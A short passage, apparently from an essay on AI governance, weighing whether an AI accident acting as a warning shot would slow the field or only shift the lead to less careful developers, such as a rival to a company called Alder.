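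The greater danger may come from developers that did not have the accidents. One reply to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* warned that a warning shot could shut down the most advanced projects while others continued in other countries or in secret. That might delay AI development but put less careful developers in the lead. The delay would not be worth that to a company like Alder, which would rather control a dangerous system itself than leave it to a rival it trusts less. Whether an accident slows the race or only changes who leads it depends on how many of the leading developers treat it as a warning about their own models.
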